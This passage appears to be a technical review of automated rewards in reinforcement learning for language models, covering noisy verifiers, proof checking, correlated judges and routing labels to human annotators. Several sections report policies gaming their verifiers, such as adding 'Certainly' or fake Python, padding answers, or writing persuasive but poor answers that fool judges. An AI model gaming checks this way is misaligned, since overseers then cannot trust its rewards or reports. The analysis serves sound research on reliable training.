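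A failed proof does not mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. Giving every solution 0 would be safe, but the policy would learn nothing from that problem. Chen and colleagues instead use a fallback called ResZero, which slightly penalises the unproved majority answer and shifts reward among the others. If s is the majority's share of the solutions, the rewards are

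majority answer: −0.01 × s + 0.01 × s²

other answers: s × (support − average support) + 0.01 × s²

where support is the share of the other non-majority solutions that give the same answer.

Suppose four solutions answer A, three answer B and one answers C, and no proof of A succeeds. Support is 2/3 for each B solution and 0 for the C solution, which averages 0.5 across the four. Each A solution receives a reward of −0.0025, each B solution 0.086 and the C solution −0.248, so the eight rewards add up to zero. The fallback prevents the policy from settling on an unproved answer, but it rewards B only because B is the second most common answer. Even if C is correct, the fallback penalises it about a hundred times as heavily as A.

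Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Source of reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Judge (Qwen2.5 72B) | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
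| Proof, with ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Proof, nothing if unproved | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, majority rewarded if unproved | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

With ResZero, proof checking matched the answer key to within 0.3 points on all three models. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority is harmful. But if the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, the reward is identical to plain majority voting. The two rows nevertheless differ by as much as 7 points. Either results vary greatly between runs, perhaps because collapse comes sooner in some, or the runs differed in a way the paper does not describe. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in the table, including most of ResZero's lead over giving no reward, are therefore weak evidence.

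The proof check is also imperfect. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the judge, but it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers, while the judge accepted 96.1%. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the original problem.

The method needs no answer key, but it relies on people's earlier work on Lean, human-written problems, and three outside models with 32 billion parameters each. The check initially added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added 80. The added time falls as training proceeds because the system stores and reuses earlier results.

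### What has to come from outside

A closed loop can help when a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. He and colleagues give the example of Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes simple arithmetic. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions well improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80% by training on its own checks. The base version of the same model improved with only one of the two checking prompts, so self-checking depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions.

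He and colleagues count this as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution works. But the model still did the checking and could make mistakes. Grade-school mathematics is also fairly easy to check, and Rentschler and Roberts saw a collapse there only after long training. The Countdown runs did not collapse, but they might have with longer training.

The benefit runs out once the policy writes answers that its judge nearly always accepts. The remaining differences in reward then come largely from the judge's mistakes, and further training makes the policy better at triggering those mistakes. An answer key, a proof checker or a person can reveal them, because their own mistakes have different causes.

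It is unclear how much outside information is enough. Rentschler and Roberts needed true answers for only 1% of problems, without selecting the problems in any special way. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. The experiments used different rewards, so the number of labels a loop needs probably depends on how strongly each label can counteract the model's own judgments.

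## How errors in an automated reward affect training

The harm from errors in an automated reward depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them. A reward that is wrong quite often can still train a good policy, and one that is rarely wrong at the start can ruin it. Random errors, which the policy cannot cause, are the simpler case, and most of their effect can be described with a single number.

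### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier gives every answer a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts wrong answers at a false-positive rate FP and rejects right ones at a false-negative rate FN, and chance alone decides which answers it misjudges. A right answer then earns 1 − FN on average, and a wrong one earns FP. The gap between them is

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect verifier has a J of 1. The gap matters because methods such as GRPO compare each answer with its group's mean reward. If a share s of the group is right, the mean is FP + J × s, and subtracting it leaves an average credit of

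right answer: J × (1 − s)

wrong answer: −J × s

With a perfect verifier, these credits would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J.

Gupta and Joshi report that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured both rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule checker, which compares the final answer with an answer key, rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is 1 − 0 − 0.104, or about 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Its J is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162, or about 0.50, which means it provides roughly half the signal of a perfect verifier.

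GRPO also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the signal proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The table applies this formula to the two MATH-500 verifiers and gives each signal as a percentage of the signal from a perfect verifier.

| Share of answers that are right | Rule checker | Model verifier |
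|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 31% |
| 50% | 90% | 51% |
| 90% | 68% | 37% |

J is a good guide when about half the answers are right, but false positives do more damage on hard problems and false negatives on easy ones. If only 10% of answers are right, there are so many wrong ones that only 22% of the answers the model verifier accepts are right.

A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. One of Cai and colleagues' two methods amounts to replacing each reward with (reward − FP)/J. For the model verifier, an accepted answer then counts as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67, so the average reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. A smaller J makes the corrected rewards larger and noisier. The other method needs only the false-negative rate, which a small language model can estimate by rechecking about 10% of the rule checker's rejections. Gupta and Joshi put the gains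 with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points. Both methods assume that errors are random.

### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues derive how the share of wrong answers, p, changes during GRPO training. In their simplest model,

rate of change of p = −(learning rate) × (J / standard deviation) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so wrong answers become rarer if J is positive and more common if it is negative. If J is zero, training does not make them rarer or more common.

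To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They took unit-test verdicts as correct and flipped them at random at set rates. The table shows the share of 594 held-out problems solved, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model solved 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
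| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The effect of training clearly changed direction at zero. Training with a verifier only slightly worse than chance removed nearly all of the model's ability, while training with one that rejected 70% of correct programs still improved it.

The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports the opposite for two smaller Qwen2.5 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The division by the standard deviation may explain the disagreement. False positives do most harm when the policy solves few problems, as Rad and colleagues' policy did, and right answers were probably much more common on GSM8K. Neither paper tests this explanation.

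Rad and colleagues also argue that random errors slow learning but don't change its final result, so that training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps. Their runs cannot confirm this, because they stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier policies still behind. On GSM8K, the accuracy gap persisted despite much more computation, but the extra computation went into more answers per problem rather than longer training, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

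The end point does change if training penalises distance from a reference model, as preference training usually does. Under the penalised objective behind DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by exp(J/β). Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time and β is 0.25. The best policy is then right 96% of the time with a perfect verifier (J = 1) but only 76% with J = 0.5, however long training lasts.

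Real models don't always follow the formula. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped. It reached 75.9% with none flipped. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although its J was higher. Even random rewards, which should teach nothing, raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One suspected reason is that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of their text. Gains on an old benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a noisy reward works.

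### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

Many verifier errors follow a pattern. For example, a verifier might accept any answer in a certain style, and a policy that drifts into that style will earn more reward. As more of the policy's answers use the style, the false-positive rate rises and J falls. Measuring J only once, before training, would not detect this drop.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied such errors by adding them to an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps. When the verifier made no errors, this raised accuracy from about 20% to 90%.

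| Error built into the verifier | What the policy learned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random acceptances or rejections | Correct arithmetic, more slowly | Usually a delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | To avoid the format | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in English | To answer in Chinese (Qwen) or confuse the language detector (OLMo) | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
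| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | To begin with that word, then mostly calculate correctly | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | To write imitation code with an arbitrary result | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% without errors, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". False negatives did much less harm, even though the third verifier rejected nearly every answer at first. A policy that learns to get around false negatives still has to solve the problem to earn its reward, whereas one that learns to cause false positives does not.

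To explain why two equally meaningless words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues used a measure called conditional advantage, the average credit that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing a word. Suppose two of four answers are right, so their true credits are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the word appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is 1/3. If it appears in one right answer and both wrong ones, it is −1/3.

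When the experiment was repeated with many three-token phrases, common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, because rewarding them reinforced a bad way of working. Common phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, because the policy kept its sound method but nearly every answer soon earned the full reward, which left it nothing more to learn from. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared.

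A verifier with a lower error rate can produce a less accurate policy. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. They then removed half of this range, so that the verifier accepted errors in only one direction. This reduced its false positives at the start of training, but the final policies were less accurate, especially OLMo's. The remaining errors apparently pushed the policy towards always guessing too high or always guessing too low.

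Occasional trusted checks helped, but the number needed depended on the error. With the perfect verifier on one step in ten, an error that had caused a plateau only delayed learning. That was not enough to prevent a collapse, which required a trusted check on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Checking every second step is far more than the 1% of anchor labels that sufficed for Rentschler and Roberts.

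### Which real errors are exploitable

Researchers chose the errors in these experiments, and real ones may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined errors in MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks with about three tests each, which some wrong programs pass. Zhang trained one group of small models on the original tests and another on about 105 extra tests per task, then scored both groups on held-out tasks using the extra tests.

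Over 400 steps, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the final policies differed by only 0.20 points on held-out tasks. An audit using rules that people had decided found genuine bugs in about 48% of the false positives, but the share of false positives did not grow during training. Each wrong program passed the tests for its own task, so the policy found no trick that worked on every task. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model or a longer run might find such a trick.

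Language-model judges are more vulnerable. Gupta and Joshi report that they tend to err by accepting wrong answers, and that some accept empty or formulaic answers unrelated to the question. Policies can learn to exploit these weaknesses without being directed to them. In one set of ten training runs, five collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Training the judges further on known failures made them much more robust and prevented those collapses, but a new search still found answers that the improved judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

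A meta-verifier that reviews only reported faults can correct only wrongful rejections, which are the less dangerous kind of error. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, so J is 0.70. A meta-verifier then dismisses 80% of the invented faults but also 10% of the real ones. The false negative rate falls to 4%, the false positive rate rises to 19%, and J rises to 0.77. Training benefits if the errors are random, but if the policy can learn which real faults the meta-verifier dismisses, training could end up worse despite the higher J.

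Gupta and Joshi similarly concluded from their 58 studies that how often a verifier makes an error matters less than whether a policy can find and reproduce it. Their evidence is narrow, however, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### From right answers to preferences

The survey mostly leaves out reward models that learn from preferences, so applying its conclusions to them is an inference. The arithmetic for random errors still applies. If a judge picks the worse of two answers with probability e, regardless of their order, then the false positive and false negative rates are both e, and J is 1 − 2e. For example, a judge that is right 80% of the time has a J of 0.6.

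Errors that depend on the content of the answers are more dangerous than random errors. Suppose the worse answer is longer in half of all pairs, and the judge picks it in 60% of those pairs and in 10% of the others. The judge is right 65% of the time overall, so its J is 0.3 and training should help. But in the pairs where the worse answer is longer, J is −0.2, and training on those pairs teaches the policy to pad its answers.

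In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Li, Kethireddy and Das tested preference labels whose errors depend on features of what is being compared. According to Gupta and Joshi, in some settings such errors seriously weakened a leading method for handling noisy labels, and a method with no special protection often did better. A technique that copes with random mistakes may therefore not protect against a judge's consistent biases.

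Over-optimisation was already a known problem in preference training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed that a policy trained hard enough against a learned reward model eventually gets worse by the standard the model was meant to predict, even as the predicted reward keeps rising. These reward models give continuous scores, so no single false-positive rate describes their errors, but those errors still cause the over-optimisation.

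### How good does a judge have to be?

If random errors only slow training down, an inexpensive judge might be good enough. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, using medical, legal and financial questions. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion in a rubric. They trained Qwen3 policies with up to 12 different judges. Three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges and graded the finished policies.

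On a sample of medical questions, grading 1,000 answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a small open model. Most of the difference came from the price per token. Averaged over all three fields, grading with Gemma cut costs by 98.8% and produced policies that scored 1.0 point below those from the best training judge. Choosing the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy cut costs by 99.7%, but the resulting policies scored an average of 2.7 points below those from the best judge. On the full set of medical questions, they scored 6.2 points lower and achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

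Those averages cover only the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters. The table gives medical scores out of 100 for all three policy sizes. Agreement is the F1 score between the judge's verdicts and those of the reference judges.

| Training judge | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 33 | 38 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 45 | 39 | 32 |
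| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 42 | 38 | 29 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 37 | 36 | 26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 34 | 17 | 3 |

Gemma barely improved the smaller policies, and GPT oss 20B made them worse. Agreement also predicted results poorly. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 score, and their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply nearly the same J, just under 0.6. But one raised the 8B policy's score by 12 points and the other lowered it by 22.

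The judge and the policy come from the same family, but that does not by itself explain the second result, because Qwen3 235B also belongs to that family and caused no such collapse. Plesner and colleagues could not identify the cause. A respectable agreement score, measured before training, therefore does not show that a meta-verifier from the policy's own family is safe to use.

The study's main limitation is that it did not train a policy with the expensive reference judges. The 1 to 3 points are measured from the best judge tried, and a reference judge might have trained an even better policy. The same reference judges also graded the results, so a bias they share with a cheap judge would look like success. Two human experts checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, but a sample of that size could easily miss an error rate of up to about 6%. Plesner and colleagues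 also chose Gemma after seeing the results and did not systematically repeat runs to measure how much scores vary by chance.

The study gives good reason to try a cheap judge before paying for an expensive one. It gives much weaker grounds for using the cheap judge without checking the resulting policy, and none for assuming that people would agree with the final scores. Human work was still essential, since the questions came from benchmarks with existing rubrics, and a badly written rubric would produce misleading scores with either judge.

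### Verifiers fall behind a better policy

A verifier can also lose accuracy without the policy exploiting a particular weakness. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. J cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejects, so Qwen2.5-72B's J was at most 0.17 on Qwen3-32B's solutions.

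Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model more often makes one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reasons consistently from it. On the strongest models' answers, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. All these models are old. Current verifiers are better, but the policies they have to check have improved too.

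In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), rule checkers rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the share was larger when stronger models wrote the answers.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarise. During training against a weak medical judge, the policy earned credit for criteria it had not met before, and the undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

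A meta-verifier from the same family as the verifier is poorly suited to stopping this decline. The answers that cause it are wrong but coherent, so the verifier often reports no fault for the meta-verifier to review. Asking the meta-verifier to search for faults itself may not help much. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9 to 13% of the wrong ones, so its J was at most 0.13, although its rejections were nearly always correct. Someone or something else therefore has to find the policy's latest mistakes before either model can learn from them.

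### Judges that make the same mistakes

Combining judges helps only as far as their errors differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli found that a panel of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent judges, according to Gupta and Joshi. A standard formula for correlated measurements shows how this can happen. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is r, then n judges are worth

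n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when r is about 0.44. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would never be worth more than 2.3. Cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to truly independent voting.

The same correlation, 0.44, would make a second check much less useful. Suppose a verifier and a meta-verifier each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, and an answer fails only if both reject it. If their errors are independent, 1% of good answers fail. With the correlation, about 5% fail, so the second check removes half of the false rejections instead of nine-tenths. Two models from one family probably share more errors than models from different companies, though the figure for Kohli's panel does not measure that. DeepSeekMath-V2 is an extreme case, since one model performs both checks.

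Shared errors also make it hard to tell whether training has worked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against various judges and graded them with a stronger reference judge. As Gupta and Joshi describe the results, policies learned to exploit judges of any size that do not reason before giving a verdict, and the reference judge could detect this. Policies trained against reasoning judges, however, wrote answers that received undeservedly high grades from the reference judge as well. One such policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, which adds to the doubt about Binghai Wang and colleagues' gain on the same test.

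A meta-verifier from the same model family as the verifier could be fooled in the same way, even if it is stronger and reasons at length. If the policy has learned to write persuasive but poor answers, both models may accept them, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Grades from people who have not seen the models' verdicts would be a better test, if those people know the subject well enough not to be persuaded too.

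## Choosing which examples go to human annotators

If models share each other's mistakes, people have to label some examples. Routing means deciding whether a model or a person labels each example. A human label that agrees with the model's label changes nothing, so human labels are worth paying for only where the model is probably wrong and the mistake would harm training. Developers don't know either of these things in advance, and routing methods differ mainly in how they estimate them. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a simple version of routing, which can send a proof to an expert when automatic checks fail to settle its label.

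### Ranking pairs by the reward gap

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft developed RLTHF, a method for finding labels that conflict with the pattern of a model's other labels.

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every preference pair from a description of the task and a list of criteria.
2. The developers train a reward model on those labels.
3. For each pair, they take the reward of the answer GPT-4o preferred and subtract the reward of the other one. A large positive gap means that the label fits what the reward model learned. A negative gap means that the reward model favours the other answer.
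4. They rank the pairs by gap and look for two sharp bends in the resulting curve, the "elbow" near the top and the "knee" near the bottom. Pairs above the elbow keep their labels.
5. If a pair's gap is further below zero than the elbow is above it, they flip the label without asking anyone.
6. People label the pairs just above that cut-off, working upwards until the budget for the round runs out.
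7. The developers train a new reward model on the pairs above the elbow, part of the middle, and several copies of each human-labelled pair. They then return to step 3.

Here is one round with ten invented pairs and a budget of two human labels.

| Pair | Gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1 | Label kept |
| B | 2.9 | Label kept |
| C (elbow) | 2.7 | Label kept |
| D | 1.3 | Label kept |
| E | 1.1 | Label kept |
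| F | 0.9 | Left out of the next training set |
| G (knee) | 0.7 | Left out of the next training set |
| H | −0.6 | A person labels it |
| I | −1.5 | A person labels it |
| J | −3.0 | Label flipped |

The elbow is at 2.7, so the cut-off for flipping is −2.7, and only J falls below it. The next reward model trains once on each of A to E and, with the paper's usual setting, four times on each of H and I. Leaving out F and G keeps doubtful labels out of training. Xu and colleagues leave out a large part of the middle at first and leave out less as the labels improve.

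### What the 6–7% figure means

Xu and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF (161,000 pairs of conversations) and TL;DR (93,000 pairs of summaries). They ran the rounds on a random quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. The method used human labels for about 9,700 pairs in HH-RLHF (6%) and 6,500 in TL;DR (7%). On held-out pairs, the reward model's accuracy reached 89.6% for HH-RLHF and 88.0% for TL;DR, compared with 74.7% and 78.8% for GPT-4o.

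They then trained policies with DPO on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred a policy's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF (%) | TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, with the same number of human labels placed at random | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7 | 60.2 |

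On TL;DR, GPT-4o's labels alone came within a point of full human labelling, so that dataset is a weak test of routing. On HH-RLHF, the more informative test, RLTHF did at least as well as full human labelling.

However, the researchers took the "human" labels for this experiment from the existing datasets instead of collecting new ones, and they altered some of them first. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped those that didn't match its predictions, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. Their reason was that both datasets contain many annotation mistakes, and policies trained on the altered labels did perform better (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF).

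This makes the 6–7% figure hard to apply to a real project. Each label the method looked up had been checked against a model trained on the whole human-labelled dataset, and a team that can afford only 6% of the labels would not have that model. The flipping also produced labels that are easy for a reward model to learn. Real annotators are less consistent, and Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labelling 6% of the pairs may also take more than 6% of the annotation time, because the pairs routed to humans are often the hard ones.

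It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right pairs. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the random baseline mixes human labels with GPT-4o's, without the repetition or the filtering. In a separate test on HH-RLHF that started from GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of targeted human labels raised accuracy from 75.0% to 75.8% without those two steps and to 87.7% with them. The paper does not report results for random selection with the same repetition and filtering, which would have been a fairer comparison.

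*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on a given mixture of human and model labels, and picks the mixture with the highest predicted performance. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models directly and by using them to choose the best of several answers. They did not test whether policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning also benefit.

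### Which corrections change the training

Some wrong labels do little damage. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics problems where the policy's own majority vote supplies the reward. They found that 20% of the labels prevented a collapse only when researchers chose the problems carefully.

The measure compares the credits that GRPO gives a group of answers under the majority vote with those it would give under the true answer. The distance between the two lists of credits (the square root of the summed squared differences) shows how much a correction would change the update, for example when five of eight answers agree on the same wrong result.

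| The other three answers | Distance |
|---|---|
| All right | 5.66 |
| One right, two wrong | 4.88 |
| All wrong | 2.83 |

If the majority answer is right, the distance is 0 and a human label would add nothing. Labels are most valuable for problems where the policy sometimes finds the right answer but the majority vote penalizes it.

Computing the distance requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts the distance instead. Two small networks learn from the labels collected so far. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers and how much they agree. The other estimates how many of the minority answers are right. CARE trains on the majority vote for the 10–25% of problems where that vote looks most reliable, requests true answers for the 20% with the largest predicted distance, and drops the rest.

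The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 model, with labels for 20% of problems except where stated.

| How the labelled problems were chosen | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Where the answers disagreed most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| By the true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
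| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Human labels barely helped here when the problems were chosen at random or for having the most disagreement, which is the obvious way to route by uncertainty. CARE beat even selection by the true distance, which it could only estimate. This is probably because CARE dropped 55–70% of the problems, while the other methods kept training on majority votes for the 80% they had not labelled. When Wang, Lu and colleagues removed those unlabelled problems, every other selection method improved, including random selection. This is evidence only that random selection failed to prevent a collapse when four-fifths of the training still relied on unchecked votes.

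The labels came from an existing answer key, so the study measures the value of correct answers and not of human judgments.

### Human labels as a guide for models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) used human labels to find where a reward model was weak, then had language models do most of the labelling in those areas. They collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

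The work began with a seed of 80,000 pairs from an earlier dataset. Language models described each pair by its task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a good answer would need. Human annotators then verified part of the seed. They had to use a search engine to check facts and a language model to run code. They could consult leading models on other questions, but they made the final decision themselves.

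In each of the eight rounds that followed, the team trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For every pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair it got right with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 brought in four pairs and 0.95 brought in one. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

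The team automated the expansion to millions of pairs. A pair needed no new label if the best reward model so far agreed with its original one. Otherwise, the language models judged the pair again. The team also trained a second reward model on only the human-verified pairs and used its agreement as a further filter.

Fewer than 20 annotators, later joined by some of the researchers, produced 2,000–3,000 labels a week over about nine months. That suggests roughly 80,000 to 120,000 human labels in all, less than half a percent of the final dataset.

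An ablation on an early version of the data used average scores on reward-model benchmarks to separate the benefit of human guidance from the benefit of more data.

| Training data | Seed data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Curated by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Curated with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected pairs flipped and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

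Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did no better than the seed data alone, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. Flipping the labels on the rejected pairs added four points with human guidance and almost nothing without it (74.5 against 74.2), because flipping helps only if the filter has found labels that are wrong.

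How much the annotators helped depended heavily on their tools. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the seed reward model by 0.4 points. The models' notes on each pair raised the gain to 1.1, and search engines and language models raised it to 3.2. "Human curation" in this study therefore means people working with models, and annotators who rely on a model's advice may repeat its mistakes. The study does not measure how often that happened.

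These results are good evidence that a small amount of careful human work can improve a very large dataset. They are weaker evidence about how much human work is needed now, because the labelling models date from 2024 and 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time at full scale, and they leave open whether newer models could do the work without human help.

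### Contested pairs

The Skywork annotators prioritised pairs that the models had marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded any pair where they could not tell which answer was better. Some of the discarded pairs were trivial, such as two answers that asked the same clarifying question in different words. Discarding these pairs saves money and makes training easier, since the team found that mixing opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as formatting.

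The drawback is that the reward model learns little about questions on which people disagree. The language models rated about 26% of pairs as moderately or highly controversial. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. The benchmark pairs they looked at also had a clear winner, so benchmark scores would probably not reflect this problem.

A better approach would distinguish pairs on which people disagree from pairs on which only the judge is uncertain. Suppose a judge gives each answer a 50% chance of being better in two different pairs. Experts would split evenly on the first pair, so asking another expert wouldn't resolve it. In the second, every expert would choose answer B, so a single label would correct the judge. Routing by total uncertainty treats both pairs the same.

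*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately, using a small statistical model fitted to the labels collected so far. On ChaosNLI, a dataset that records disagreement between people, ranking items by the judge's epistemic uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, for the same number of expert labels. But choosing the items with the fewest labels did just as well, and it doesn't need the statistical model.

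*Who Should We Listen to More?* allocates a limited number of human labels according to how accurately the resulting training data represents each of several personas, and a model labels the remaining comparisons. This method records disagreement, whereas the Skywork protocol removes it.

### Choosing which answers to compare

The methods above start with fixed pairs, but developers can also choose which two answers to compare. Statisticians treat this as experimental design, where each new comparison should add as much information as possible. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for choosing the pairs with the smallest reward differences, because they are the most ambiguous. Liu, Shi and Sun caution that many design methods rely on simplified approximations of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are.

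*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that a policy learns most from the opposite kind of pair. Thirty models answered each prompt, and a selection rule chose two of the answers for labelling. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The policy scores average four benchmarks, and the reward-model scores come from RewardBench 2.

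| How the two answers were chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model against a small one, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training on the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse policy than training on random ones, and a reward model that was about as good (differences below 0.02 are within the noise). Uncertain comparisons are not quite the same as near-ties, so this result does not refute the theoretical argument. Still, two answers of similar quality give a policy little to learn from. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large differences in quality produced a better policy than training on 60,000 random pairs.

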